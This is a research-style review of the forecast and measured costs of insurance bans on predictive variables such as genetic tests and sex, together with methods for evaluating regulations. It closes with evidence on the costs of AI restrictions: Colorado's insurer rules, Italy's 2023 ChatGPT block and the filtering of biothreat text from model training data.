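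This estimate is rough. It overstates the cost by counting the full payout and ignoring the premiums these customers would pay. But it also counts people who already have a diagnosis, when the hidden risk comes from healthy carriers. It assumes that carriers apply for insurance no more often than anyone else, and it leaves out every other genetic disease. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only A$36 per decision.

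### Why the Canadian forecasts differed so much

Five years before the Act, Canada's privacy commissioner published *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban* (Hoy and Durnin, 2012), which concluded that a ban would have no significant negative effects on insurers or the life insurance market in the near future. The paper relied on simulations by the actuary Angus Macdonald, which suggested that premiums would rise by about 3% at most.

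The actuarial profession's forecast was at least ten times as high. In the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014), the researcher Bob Howard said premiums for term insurance, which covers a fixed number of years, could rise by 30% for men and 50% for women. The Institute (2016) repeated these figures when it asked legislators to let insurers see test results for larger policies.

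*Inherited Heart Disorders and Implications for Life Insurance and Health Insurance*, a presentation by Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald (2018), later compared the two models. It is a critique, and Macdonald developed one of the models, but it sets out the assumptions clearly. The table adds Lombardo's forecast for the United States, which adapts Howard's model.

| Model | Genetic disorders | Cover that carriers buy | Forecast |
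|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald | 6 | The usual amount, but more often | Premiums +0.1% to +2.9% |
| Howard | 13 | $1 million, for 75% of those who test positive | Premiums +30% (men), +50% (women) |
| Lombardo | 13 | $700,000 on average at first | Claims on new policies +4% to +8% |

Macdonald's model follows imaginary members of at-risk families as they take tests, buy insurance, fall ill and die. In its worst case for life insurance, people who test positive buy cover at a rate of 25% a year and others at 1%. Premiums then rise by 0.6% for women and 0.4% for men if insurers can use family history, and by 2.0% for women and 1.2% for men if they cannot. The top of the range, 2.9%, is for critical illness insurance, which pays out when someone develops a serious disease.

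The amount of cover explains part of the gap between the forecasts. Macdonald's results rise roughly in proportion to the size of the policies, so if genetic carriers bought four times the usual amount, 0.6% would become about 2.4%, still far below 30%.

The choice of genes matters more. In one version of Howard's model, four inherited heart conditions account for $305 million of the $405 million annual cost, while Huntington disease accounts for $3 million and breast cancer for $5 million. Macdonald's six disorders include none of the heart conditions. Without those four conditions, the share of claims from people who tested positive would fall from 12% to about 3%.

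Haçarız and colleagues doubt that these heart conditions would cost so much. For hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, early studies of severely ill patients found that at least 3% died each year. Later studies found a rate of about 1%, but they counted some resuscitated patients as deaths. At ages 30 to 59, only 0.56% actually died each year. Many carriers also have symptoms that an insurer can ask about.

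Doctors usually offer these tests only after someone in the family falls ill, and about half of the relatives decline. People who learn that they carry the gene therefore usually have a family history to disclose, a fact that Howard's model leaves out.

Such forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. Lombardo's model assumes that one American in 30 takes a genetic test each year and that carriers buy $700,000 of cover. Halving both figures cuts the forecast increase by 75%, from between 4% and 8% to between 1% and 2%, because the two changes multiply, as in the formula above. Neither figure was well known at the time, and Lombardo urged insurers to find better data on both.

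### Do people act on what they learn?

The best evidence that people at high genetic risk are more likely to buy insurance comes from long-term care insurance. In a study of people at risk of Huntington disease, the economist Emily Oster and colleagues (2010) found that those with the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own such a policy. People with the disease often need years of care, so a policy at the standard price is a very good deal for them.

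A variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but does not make it certain. *Genetic Testing in Underwriting* (Born, 2019) describes a study of people who took a test for the variant. Within a year, 17% of those who tested positive had changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 2% of those who tested negative and 4% of those who did not receive their results. Nobody reduced their cover. The participants were in a randomised trial, so the comparison with people who got no results is fair, but there were only 148 participants.

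The same study found no sign that people bought more life insurance after a positive result. This makes sense because Alzheimer's disease raises the expected cost of care more than it raises the chance of dying young.

The evidence on life insurance and the breast cancer genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, is mixed. Born cites two studies of women tested for BRCA1 that could not confirm adverse selection. A third study, by Katrina Armstrong and colleagues (2003), found that women who learned they had a higher risk of breast cancer tended to buy more life insurance. Women with these genes can reduce their risk through screening or surgery, so a positive result does not always make life insurance a bargain.

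None of these results contradicts the rare-carrier calculation. Oster and colleagues found a value of k of up to five, but p for Huntington disease is tiny. The Alzheimer's result is more worrying for insurers because roughly a quarter of people of European descent carry at least one copy of the APOE variant. If most of them knew, p would be thousands of times as high as for Huntington disease. A law like Florida's, which covers long-term care insurance, therefore carries more risk than one that covers only life insurance.

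### What anyone has measured since the laws

When Australian officials prepared their ban in 2024, they looked for evidence that similar restrictions had harmed insurers in other countries. They found none, and the insurers and other groups they consulted supplied none. But the Treasury cited no study that had measured the effect on premiums and found it small. Fernando and colleagues (2024) compared Canadian insurers' application forms from before and after the 2017 Act. That comparison can show whether insurers changed their questions, but not what happened to prices or coverage.

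The lack of reported harm still counts against the largest forecast. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries expected insurers to raise premiums to cover extra claims. If premiums had risen by 30% to 50%, customers and regulators would probably have noticed, and the industry would have had good reason to tell the Australian government. But a rise of 0.5% could have gone unreported, because premiums change by more than that for other reasons.

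It also cannot rule out a slow increase. Canada's Act is only nine years old, and in Lombardo's model total claims rise by less than 1% in the first ten years. They rise by more than 5% by the thirtieth year, as new policies replace old ones and customers reach the ages at which they die.

Bans on using genetic information can also remove the data researchers need to study the bans' effects. After the EU's gender ban, insurers could still compare men's and women's claims. But Lombardo points out that if insurers cannot ask who has taken a genetic test, they cannot find out whether those customers claim more. Australia's Actuaries Institute supports the new law but wants the government to help collect data on testing across the population. It had earlier warned that a ban with no financial limit would eventually raise premiums for everyone.

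Data from before Australia's ban suggest how much information insurers lost. In 2022, life insurers made more than 200,000 decisions about applicants, and only 1,674 involved a genetic test. The test made no difference in 1,353 of those cases, helped the customer in 231 and hurt the customer in 90. Insurers still offered cover to most of those 90 customers, but at a higher price or with an exclusion.

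These figures understate the number of people the ban could affect, because the moratorium already stopped insurers from asking about genetic test results for smaller policies. Some people may also have decided not to apply because of a bad result, or not to take a test at all.

The evidence that insurers treated people unfairly before the bans is also weak. Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard (2013), in *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, reviewed more than 20 years of studies and found clear individual cases of discrimination. But most of the studies used methods too weak to show how common such cases were or how much harm they did, and the research covered only a few well-known conditions. Joly and colleagues concluded that new policy was extremely difficult to justify on this evidence alone. They thought legislators should also consider people's fear of discrimination, which can do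 harm even if discrimination is rare.

### Are people more willing to be tested?

Australia's main reason for the ban was that people were avoiding useful tests because they feared for their insurance. How many did so depends heavily on how researchers ask:

- In a 2023 Monash University report on the moratorium, 39% of health practitioners said that patients had delayed testing because of life insurance. This is a share of practitioners, so it does not show how many patients delayed.
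- Another Australian project offered DNA screening to 10,000 young adults. Of the people who registered interest but did not take part, 591 answered a survey, and 57% of these cited insurance. But 7,642 people had dropped out. If nobody else among them was worried about insurance, the true share would be about 4%.
- In two studies cited by the Actuaries Institute, only 4% and 6% of people gave insurance as their main reason for declining a test.

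These results do not necessarily conflict, because a person can worry about insurance and still have a more important reason to decline the test. None of these surveys measured how many people would take the test if the worry disappeared, which is the number needed to estimate a law's effect.

Among people in Ovarian Cancer Australia's surveys who had declined a genetic test, the share who gave life insurance as a reason fell from 26% in 2018 to 13% in 2022, after the moratorium began. The moratorium may have caused the drop, but there was no comparison group, and the 2018 and 2022 surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

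The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker ran a better test, comparing genetic testing for cancer risk across US states with different privacy laws. They found no effect from laws against genetic discrimination. Testing was more common where patients controlled who else could see their results, and less common where the law required doctors to obtain informed consent, perhaps because the forms drew patients' attention to the risks. Most of the state laws against discrimination applied to health insurance, so a life insurance ban could have a different effect. But the study is a reason to doubt that a ban on discrimination alone will increase testing much.

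In its forecast, the Australian Treasury assumed that fear about life insurance prevented between 1% and 10% of genetic tests each year and that a total ban would remove this fear completely. On that basis, between 38 and 418 more people a year would learn of a raised risk, and the ban would bring an average net benefit of A$6.6 million. If the ban had no effect on testing, as Miller and Tucker found for the US laws, this benefit would disappear.

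### Why the calm may not last

Everything so far depends on the dangerous genes being rare, or on few people knowing they have them, so Hoy and Durnin limited their forecast to the near future. They expected testing to become cheaper and more common, and they warned that a ban could encourage people to take a test before deciding how much insurance to buy. They also noted that people with a short life expectancy can sell their life insurance to investors, which gives them a reason to buy far more than their families need.

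Polygenic scores are a larger potential problem because everyone has one for heart disease, while only a few people carry the Huntington mutation. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a person's risk of a disease.

Suppose a score identifies the fifth of people whose risk is twice everyone else's, so that the same £100,000 of cover costs £400 for them and £200 for the rest. While nobody knows their score, everyone pays the average, £240. Now suppose people learn their scores but insurers cannot use them. If the high-risk fifth then buys 50% more cover than the others, the price rises to about £255.

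That is a 6% increase, more than ten times the effect of the rare gene, even though the high-risk group has only twice the normal risk. The increase would be larger if low-risk people responded by buying less insurance. The economists Eduardo Azevedo, Jonathan Beauchamp and Richard Karlsson Linnér warn that adverse selection in critical illness insurance could become severe as genetic prediction improves.

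Their warning is a forecast too, and it depends on the same quantities as the Canadian ones. Many people may never look up their scores, or may not act on them. Insurers can also measure some of the same risk through factors such as blood pressure, cholesterol and family history, so a score gives customers less of an advantage than its predictive power suggests. Some people with high scores will also take better care of their health.

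Insurers worry partly because they fix the price of a life policy for many years. Born gives the example of 10,000 men aged 40 who each buy a ten-year policy worth $100,000. If the insurer expects 188 deaths, it breaks even at $226.30 a year. If 192 die, it would have needed about $231, but it can charge the higher price only to later customers. If deaths are 20% above the estimate, the insurer runs out of money for these policies in the fifth year. Born concludes that a ban could greatly increase the risk of insolvency, but the 20% is an arbitrary, illustrative figure.

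US states are still debating what to do, and in 2026 Anya Prince and Theresa Eckel published guiding questions for them in *Science*. Existing rules and proposals offer several compromises. The British code's £500,000 limit stops people with the Huntington mutation from buying very large policies without disclosing it, which keeps k low. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries wanted a much lower limit, about C$190,000 for life insurance. A 2019 amendment proposed in Florida would have let insurers use genetic information if they could justify it with statistics on actual or expected claims.

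Limits can still deter people from testing. Under Australia's moratorium, one family told the Treasury that it had decided against testing because A$500,000 would not make up for the loss of a parent, even on a low income. The government chose a total ban, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026), with a review every five years, the first due around 2031. If Australian claims rise as slowly as in Lombardo's model, the first reviewers will see almost no change, even if a large increase is coming.

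## How accurate were the forecasts, and what makes a later measurement trustworthy?

Australia's reviewers will have a forecast to compare with the results when they report in about 2031. Most of the other bans lack either a forecast or a measurement, or have both but for different things. In the table, the forecasts for European car insurance and annuities come from ABI (2010), and the one for life insurance comes from Oxera's 2011 study. A blank cell means that the works cited so far give no such figure, though one may exist elsewhere.

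| Ban | Forecast | Forecaster | Best later estimate | Same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.C., HIV tests, 1986 | | | | |
| New York, community rating, 1993 | More people insured | Supporters | Coverage unchanged, or 9.5 points lower | Yes, but no number |
| New Jersey, community rating, 1993 | | | | |
| EU, sex in car insurance, 2012 | Women under 25: +25% | Insurers | Women aged 23: +11% to +15% | Nearly (ages differ) |
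| EU, sex in annuities, 2012 | Men: −2% or more | Insurers | Men aged 65: −2.7% | Nearly |
| EU, sex in life insurance, 2012 | Women aged 40: +30% or more | Insurers | | |
| EU, sex in German health insurance, 2012 | | | Gap in switching rates: −0.4 points | |
| California, sex in car insurance, 2019 | Up to $500 a year | Consumer group | Gap among under-25s: −4 to −6 points | No (maximum, average) |
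| Chile, sex in health insurance, 2020 | Women's share: +11 points | Researcher | Women's share: +2.6 to +3.1 points | Yes, but ban partial |
| Washington, credit in insurance, 2021 | As many rises as falls | Regulator behind the ban | Lowest scores −$175, highest +$100 | No (number, size) |
| Chile, deleted defaults, 2012 | | | Total borrowing: −3.5% | |
| US states, employer credit checks | Black applicants gain | Supporters | Their job-finding rate: −3 points | Yes, but no number |
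| US, ban-the-box | More hiring of people with records | Supporters | Little or no change | Yes, but no number |
| Canada, genetic tests, 2017 | At most +3%, or +30% to +50% | Privacy commissioner; actuaries | | |
| Australia, genetic tests, 2026 | A$3.60 per decision | Government behind the ban | | |

Only three rows have numbers for both the forecast and a later measurement of roughly the same quantity. The forecast was much too high for Chilean health insurance, about right for men's annuities and possibly too high for young women's car insurance. Three cases are too few to conclude that forecasters exaggerate, or that insurers exaggerate more than others. The supporters' forecasts had no numbers, so they could be wrong only about the direction of the effect, and they probably were wrong about it for black job applicants.

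### Forecasts of other regulations

Economists have checked far more forecasts of environmental and workplace safety rules. The cost of these rules is mostly spending on equipment rather than a transfer between customers, but the forecasters also had to guess how firms would respond. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates.

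Later reviews have repeated the comparison. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005), from the White House budget office, covered 47 rules and had later cost estimates for 40. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised new case studies with eight federal cost comparisons. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but could judge the total cost of only three of the rules.

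| Review | Rules compared | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | | 3 |
| OMB | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Except for Fraas and colleagues, the reviewers counted a forecast as about right if it was within roughly 25% of the later estimate.

A forecast of total cost can prove too high because firms ignore the rule. Suppose a regulator forecasts that 100 factories will each spend $200,000 on filters, or $20 million in all. If half of them ignore the rule, the total is only $10 million, even though the forecast cost per factory was exactly right. Something similar happened with a 1970s rule on coke ovens from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because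 many firms did not fully comply. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the longer working paper behind the 2000 article, says of such cases, "Society pays less, and it gets less." The bans on employer credit checks may be another example, since they seem to have reduced checks only slightly.

For this reason, Harrington and colleagues also compared unit costs, such as the cost per ton of pollution removed. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as too high.

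The four rows of the table cannot be added up, because the reviews overlap and sometimes contradict each other. For example, when EPA banned the weedkiller dinoseb, it let peanut farmers use paraquat, which was cheaper. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the forecast of total cost had been too high. OMB classed the same forecast as too low, partly because paraquat was less effective and nobody had estimated the resulting crop losses.

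### Which rules get reviewed

The reviewed rules are not a random sample either. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits. Such incentives are rare in regulation, but they produce public prices that economists can study. Agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight. By the paper's classifications, they overestimated the unit cost of five of the other 17 rules, underestimated it for six and forecast it accurately for six. The apparent tendency to overestimate unit costs therefore comes entirely from the market-incentive rules.

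The other reviews have similar problems. Thirteen of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's sample restricted pesticides, and the forecast for one of these, which affected strawberry growers, was 24 times too high. Hahn, Litan and Malik later commented on OMB's work, saying it should describe the shortcomings of such comparisons. Five of the six overestimates in Morgenstern's review come from a single study of appliance standards. That study attributed every price fall beyond the forecast to the standards, though better technology might have made the appliances cheaper anyway.

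Morgenstern's team had hoped to study entire classes of rules instead of picking individual ones, but the data were not good enough. Kopits, McGartland and colleagues report in *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* that EPA (2014) also found little usable cost information for its four case studies, which covered five rules. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern one programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits, because power plants have to report unusually detailed data. Fraas and colleagues declined to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

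Research on predictive variables depends just as much on data, which helps explain why economists have measured much more about home insurance in Washington than about life insurance after the EU ban.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Forecasters often assume that people won't change their behavior. US officials estimated that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. According to Harrington and colleagues, the farmers found ways to protect their herds and destroyed three animals. Fraas and colleagues found that firms complied differently than EPA expected under 10 of the 13 rules. Some paper mills, for example, made less bleached paper instead of buying equipment to clean up after the bleaching.

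In insurance, the same assumption can make a forecast understate the losses from a ban, because a forecast that assumes every customer stays in the market leaves out any loss from customers leaving. This matters little for compulsory car insurance, but the Geneva Association (2014), an insurance industry think tank, expected larger effects on life insurance and annuities, where customers can stop buying and put their money in investment funds instead.

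Another common mistake is to report one group's price change as the cost of the ban. ABI forecast that prices would rise by almost 25% for young women and fall by 10% for young men, so at least part of the rise was a transfer from young women to young men.

Firms also find substitutes that forecasters miss. When EPA first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial method of making the refrigerant HFC-134a. Within about five years, most new American car air conditioners used it. But a cheaper substitute may work less well. After OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead, smelters relied on protective gear instead of the cleaner equipment the agency had expected, and the air in the plants stayed heavily contaminated for years. Similarly, an employer who replaces a credit check with a degree requirement may spend nothing on the change but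 choose worse candidates.

A forecast can be right about the final outcome but wrong about the timing. In its forecast for the renewable fuel programme, EPA concentrated on the long run and overlooked the problems of starting a new industry. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed exceeded the forecast cost by up to 1,400%. The simulation of Chile's health insurance ban also focused on the long run. Genetic tests carry the opposite risk, because low costs in the first decade may be a poor guide to costs in the third.

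Forecasts of premiums often leave out compliance costs. The actuaries who modelled the EU ban for British car insurers recalculated expected claims but left out the expense of new pricing models and forms. Environmental forecasters count compliance spending, but usually omit managers' time and the innovations that firms put off. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the entire economy in which the long-run cost of environmental regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct compliance spending, but they note that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes.

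Some errors come from the forecasting process itself. Agencies may deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost to protect a rule in court, or soften the rule at the last minute without updating the forecast. Companies complain when an agency's estimate is too low, but have no reason to correct one that is too high. They also have a reason to exaggerate costs in their own forecasts. An early review by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry overestimated pollution control spending by somewhat more than EPA did.

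Fraas and colleagues found that the most common problem, in 8 of the 13 rules, was a wrong baseline, or a poor estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Forecasts for the sulphur dioxide programme missed about two million tons of reductions that happened for other reasons, such as railway deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) adds that a wrong baseline makes forecasts of benefits uncertain too, because some of the benefits would have arrived anyway.

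### Difference-in-differences

Retrospective studies, like forecasts, need an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. In 2000, OSHA issued a rule to prevent muscle and joint injuries at work, and forecast that it would reduce them from 647,344 to 517,344 a year within ten years. Congress overturned the rule before it took effect. OMB reported that the number had fallen to 435,180 by 2003 anyway. If the rule had stayed in place, a simple comparison of injuries before and after would have made it look even more successful than OSHA had predicted.

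To write difference-in-differences as a formula, let A be the average outcome in the affected group and U the average in the unaffected group, with 0 for before the ban and 1 for after it. The estimated effect is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

The true effect is A₁ − A₁\*, where A₁\* is what the affected group's outcome would have been without the ban. Nobody can observe A₁\*, so researchers assume that, without the ban, both groups would have changed by the same amount:

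A₁\* − A₀ = U₁ − U₀

The parallel trends assumption is that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the ban, even if they started at different levels. If the affected group's outcome would have grown by £20 more than the other group's anyway, the estimate is £20 too high.

Suppose average premiums rise from £600 to £690 in a state with a ban, and from £500 to £550 in a state without one. If premiums would have risen by the same number of pounds in both states without the ban, its estimated effect is £90 − £50 = £40. But they might instead have risen by the same percentage. The second state's 10% rise would then have taken the first state's premium to £660, making the effect £30. The two assumptions can't both be right, because the states started at different prices.

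Researchers therefore check whether the groups moved in parallel for several years before the ban, and on which scale. In New York, coverage had been falling relative to Pennsylvania before community rating, so the choice of starting year changed the result. Earlier parallel movement makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it, since something else could affect one group just as the ban begins.

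### What can spoil the comparison

**Anticipation.** If firms respond before the ban starts, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. For example, comparing British car insurance premiums just before and just after the EU ban would miss most of the narrowing in the gap between young men's and young women's premiums. Measuring from before the announcement avoids this, but a longer period gives unrelated events more time to affect prices.

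If another law changes at about the same time as a ban, as Britain's law on injury claims did, one way to separate their effects is to study people whom only the other law affected, such as the 44-year-old drivers in the British quotes. A ban that begins and then ends, as in Washington, provides better evidence.

**Changing composition.** An average can fall even when every price rises. Suppose 50 customers pay £500 and 50 pay £900, an average of £700. All prices then rise by 5%, and 20 of the higher-paying customers leave. The average among those who remain is £682.50, a fall of 2.5%. Following the same people, or requesting quotes for the same imaginary customers, solves this problem for prices. Researchers must then make a separate count of the people who left, because they may have lost the most.

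**Spillover.** The ban may also affect the control group, which is supposed to be unaffected. If women's premiums rise by £50 and men's fall by £50, using men as the control group gives an effect of £100, twice the true change for women. Morgenstern warns of the same problem when regulated and unregulated firms compete in one market, since the unregulated firms may gain the customers that the regulated firms lose. Morgenstern suggests looking for a control group in another industry with no plausible connection to the regulated one. Such firms are safer from spillover but may have less in common with the regulated firms, which makes parallel trends harder to believe.

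### When "no significant effect" is compatible with a large cost

One case study in Morgenstern's review examined a rule that required American egg farmers to control *Salmonella*. The economist Randall Lutter compared illnesses from the strain that occurs almost only in eggs with illnesses from other strains common in poultry, before and after the rule. He could not reject the hypothesis that the rule had no effect. This does not show that it had none, and an effect the study missed could be worth a lot of money.

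Suppose 5 million people can choose whether to buy health insurance, and economists forecast that a ban will reduce the share with cover by 2 percentage points, or 100,000 people. If each of them valued the cover at £500 a year more than it cost to provide, the ban would cause an efficiency loss of £50 million a year.

A later study then estimates that coverage did not change, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as for the preferred New York estimate. An estimate is conventionally called statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 2.7 points. A fall of 2.7 points would mean about 137,000 people losing their cover, at a cost of £69 million a year. The study finds "no significant effect", but its results are compatible with a loss larger than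 the forecast, no loss, or a rise in coverage.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If coverage really fell by 2 points, a study with this standard error would find a significant fall only about 30% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. For a 2-point fall, the limit is about 0.7 points, half the actual standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the study would need about four times as many.

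Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In this example, a fall must be at least 2.7 points to be significant, over a third more than the true fall of 2 points. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see exaggerated effects from small studies and may never hear about the studies without significant results.

When only one state has a ban, a factory closure or a local price war there can look like an effect of the ban, no matter how many residents answer the survey. The study of California's gender ban has this weakness. Data from more states, or from the same state after it lifts a ban, would reduce this uncertainty.

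A null result is more useful when researchers convert its confidence interval into money and state the largest loss they cannot rule out. Better still, officials can plan the measurement before the rule begins. Morgenstern recommends that they choose the outcomes, control group and data in advance, and calculate the sample size they will need. Fraas and colleagues also want a plan in place when the rule is adopted, because agencies may otherwise never collect the data a later study needs.

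## What has been measured so far about the cost of restricting AI?

Restrictions on AI are much newer than bans on predictive variables, and researchers have measured the costs of only a few. A capability restriction is a law, company policy or design choice that stops an AI system from learning, offering or being used for something it could otherwise do. It can take several forms:

- A government or company can block access to a service in one country.
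- A developer can filter dangerous material out of the text that a model learns from.
- A developer can train a finished model to refuse some requests, or use a second program to screen requests and answers.
- A law can limit what firms use a model for, or what data they feed into it.

Different restrictions burden different people. Blocking a service, for example, affects all its users, while a refusal affects only the person who made the request.

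### Colorado's rules for insurers

Limits on use are the AI restrictions most similar to bans on predictive variables. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as shopping habits or court records, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other traits. The law also covers algorithms and predictive models that use such data. The state's insurance regulator introduced rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require insurers to document their data and models and check them for unfair discrimination.

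California's gender ban removed one variable from every car insurer's formula. Colorado's law allows an insurer to keep a variable unless its use discriminates unfairly, so how much information insurers lose depends on how strictly the regulator tests for that. There seems to be no published estimate yet of the Colorado law's effect on premiums or coverage.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting such data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Because the block was sudden and covered only one country, economists could estimate its effects using difference-in-differences.

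*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. On a normal day, about 2.4% of those who listed an employer or other organisation published a new release of their software. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

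By the third working day, the effect on releases had disappeared. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block. On the first working day, Italians searched Google much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor bridges, another way to get around blocks, rose by about 9% over the week.

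A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It used more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain as a comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output. Italians were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or requested change) on a given day, but closing an issue is rare. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive. The chance that they produced anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

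One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers that beginners failed to notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, though this is weak evidence about current models.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban using 16 weeks of data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured output by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, and found that Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%). It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

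Judging by the weekly figures, the estimated fall of 6.4% seems slightly too high. In the first two weeks of the data, in February, Italian output relative to the other countries was 6% to 7% higher than just before the ban. These differences are not statistically significant, but they raise the pre-ban average. Without those two weeks, the estimate would be about 5%.

The two research teams disagree about whether beginners gained or lost. Study length may not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' overall results were similar when they used only the first week of the ban. But the teams used different comparison countries, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group covered about half of all users, not the newest quarter. Applying both definitions to the same data would show how much the choice of definition matters.

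Both teams also measured the average effect on all Italian programmers, including those who did not use ChatGPT and those who got around the block. If a third of programmers relied on ChatGPT and half of those used a VPN to keep it, only a sixth would have lost access, and a 6.4% fall in average output would mean a 38% fall for that group. Workarounds reduce both the measured cost of a restriction and its intended benefit, much as proxies do for a banned variable.

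Some programmers may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They took this as evidence against much switching, although switching would produce a smaller fall where Copilot worked. The estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the two groups.

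These results cannot be applied to a ban today. Programmers now rely on AI for much more of their work, so losing it would do more harm, but they also have many more services to switch to if a government blocks only one. Four weeks is also too short to show whether firms would reorganise their work, hire more people or move elsewhere.

### Italian share prices

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used share prices to estimate what investors expected Italy's ban to cost. It matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. It counted firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to AI. During the ban, the shares of exposed Italian firms returned about 9% less than those of other Italian firms, after subtracting the same difference among the matched firms.

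This gap is too large to be explained by four weeks' lost work. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, which would also explain why the gap did not clearly close in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But unrelated bad news at a few companies could have had the same effect, especially since the calculation gives large companies more weight.

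The 9% is also a difference between two groups of firms, and the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have protected large, established firms from smaller rivals that used AI. If so, part of the 9% is a transfer between firms.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is better evidence that the ban affected people's work, because news about a company should reach both groups. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing.

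In *A cautionary tale*, Savat (2023) reports that Bertomeu criticised the Italian authority for acting without weighing costs and benefits. The studies of the ban cover only the costs, since none estimates what the age checks and the new right to object were worth to users.

### Filtering what a model learns

A developer that filters training data must first use computing power to find the dangerous text, and it loses useful knowledge when it removes that text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

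The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase of training to a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories. The classifier cleared enough of them to reduce the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

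The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology, and they still resisted learning it after further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. But the models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. This weakens the protection, but it also lets a developer give trusted researchers the missing knowledge.

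The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts its precision at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was not hazardous. One reason the models still performed well may be that O'Brien and colleagues reused other documents to keep the total amount of training text the same.

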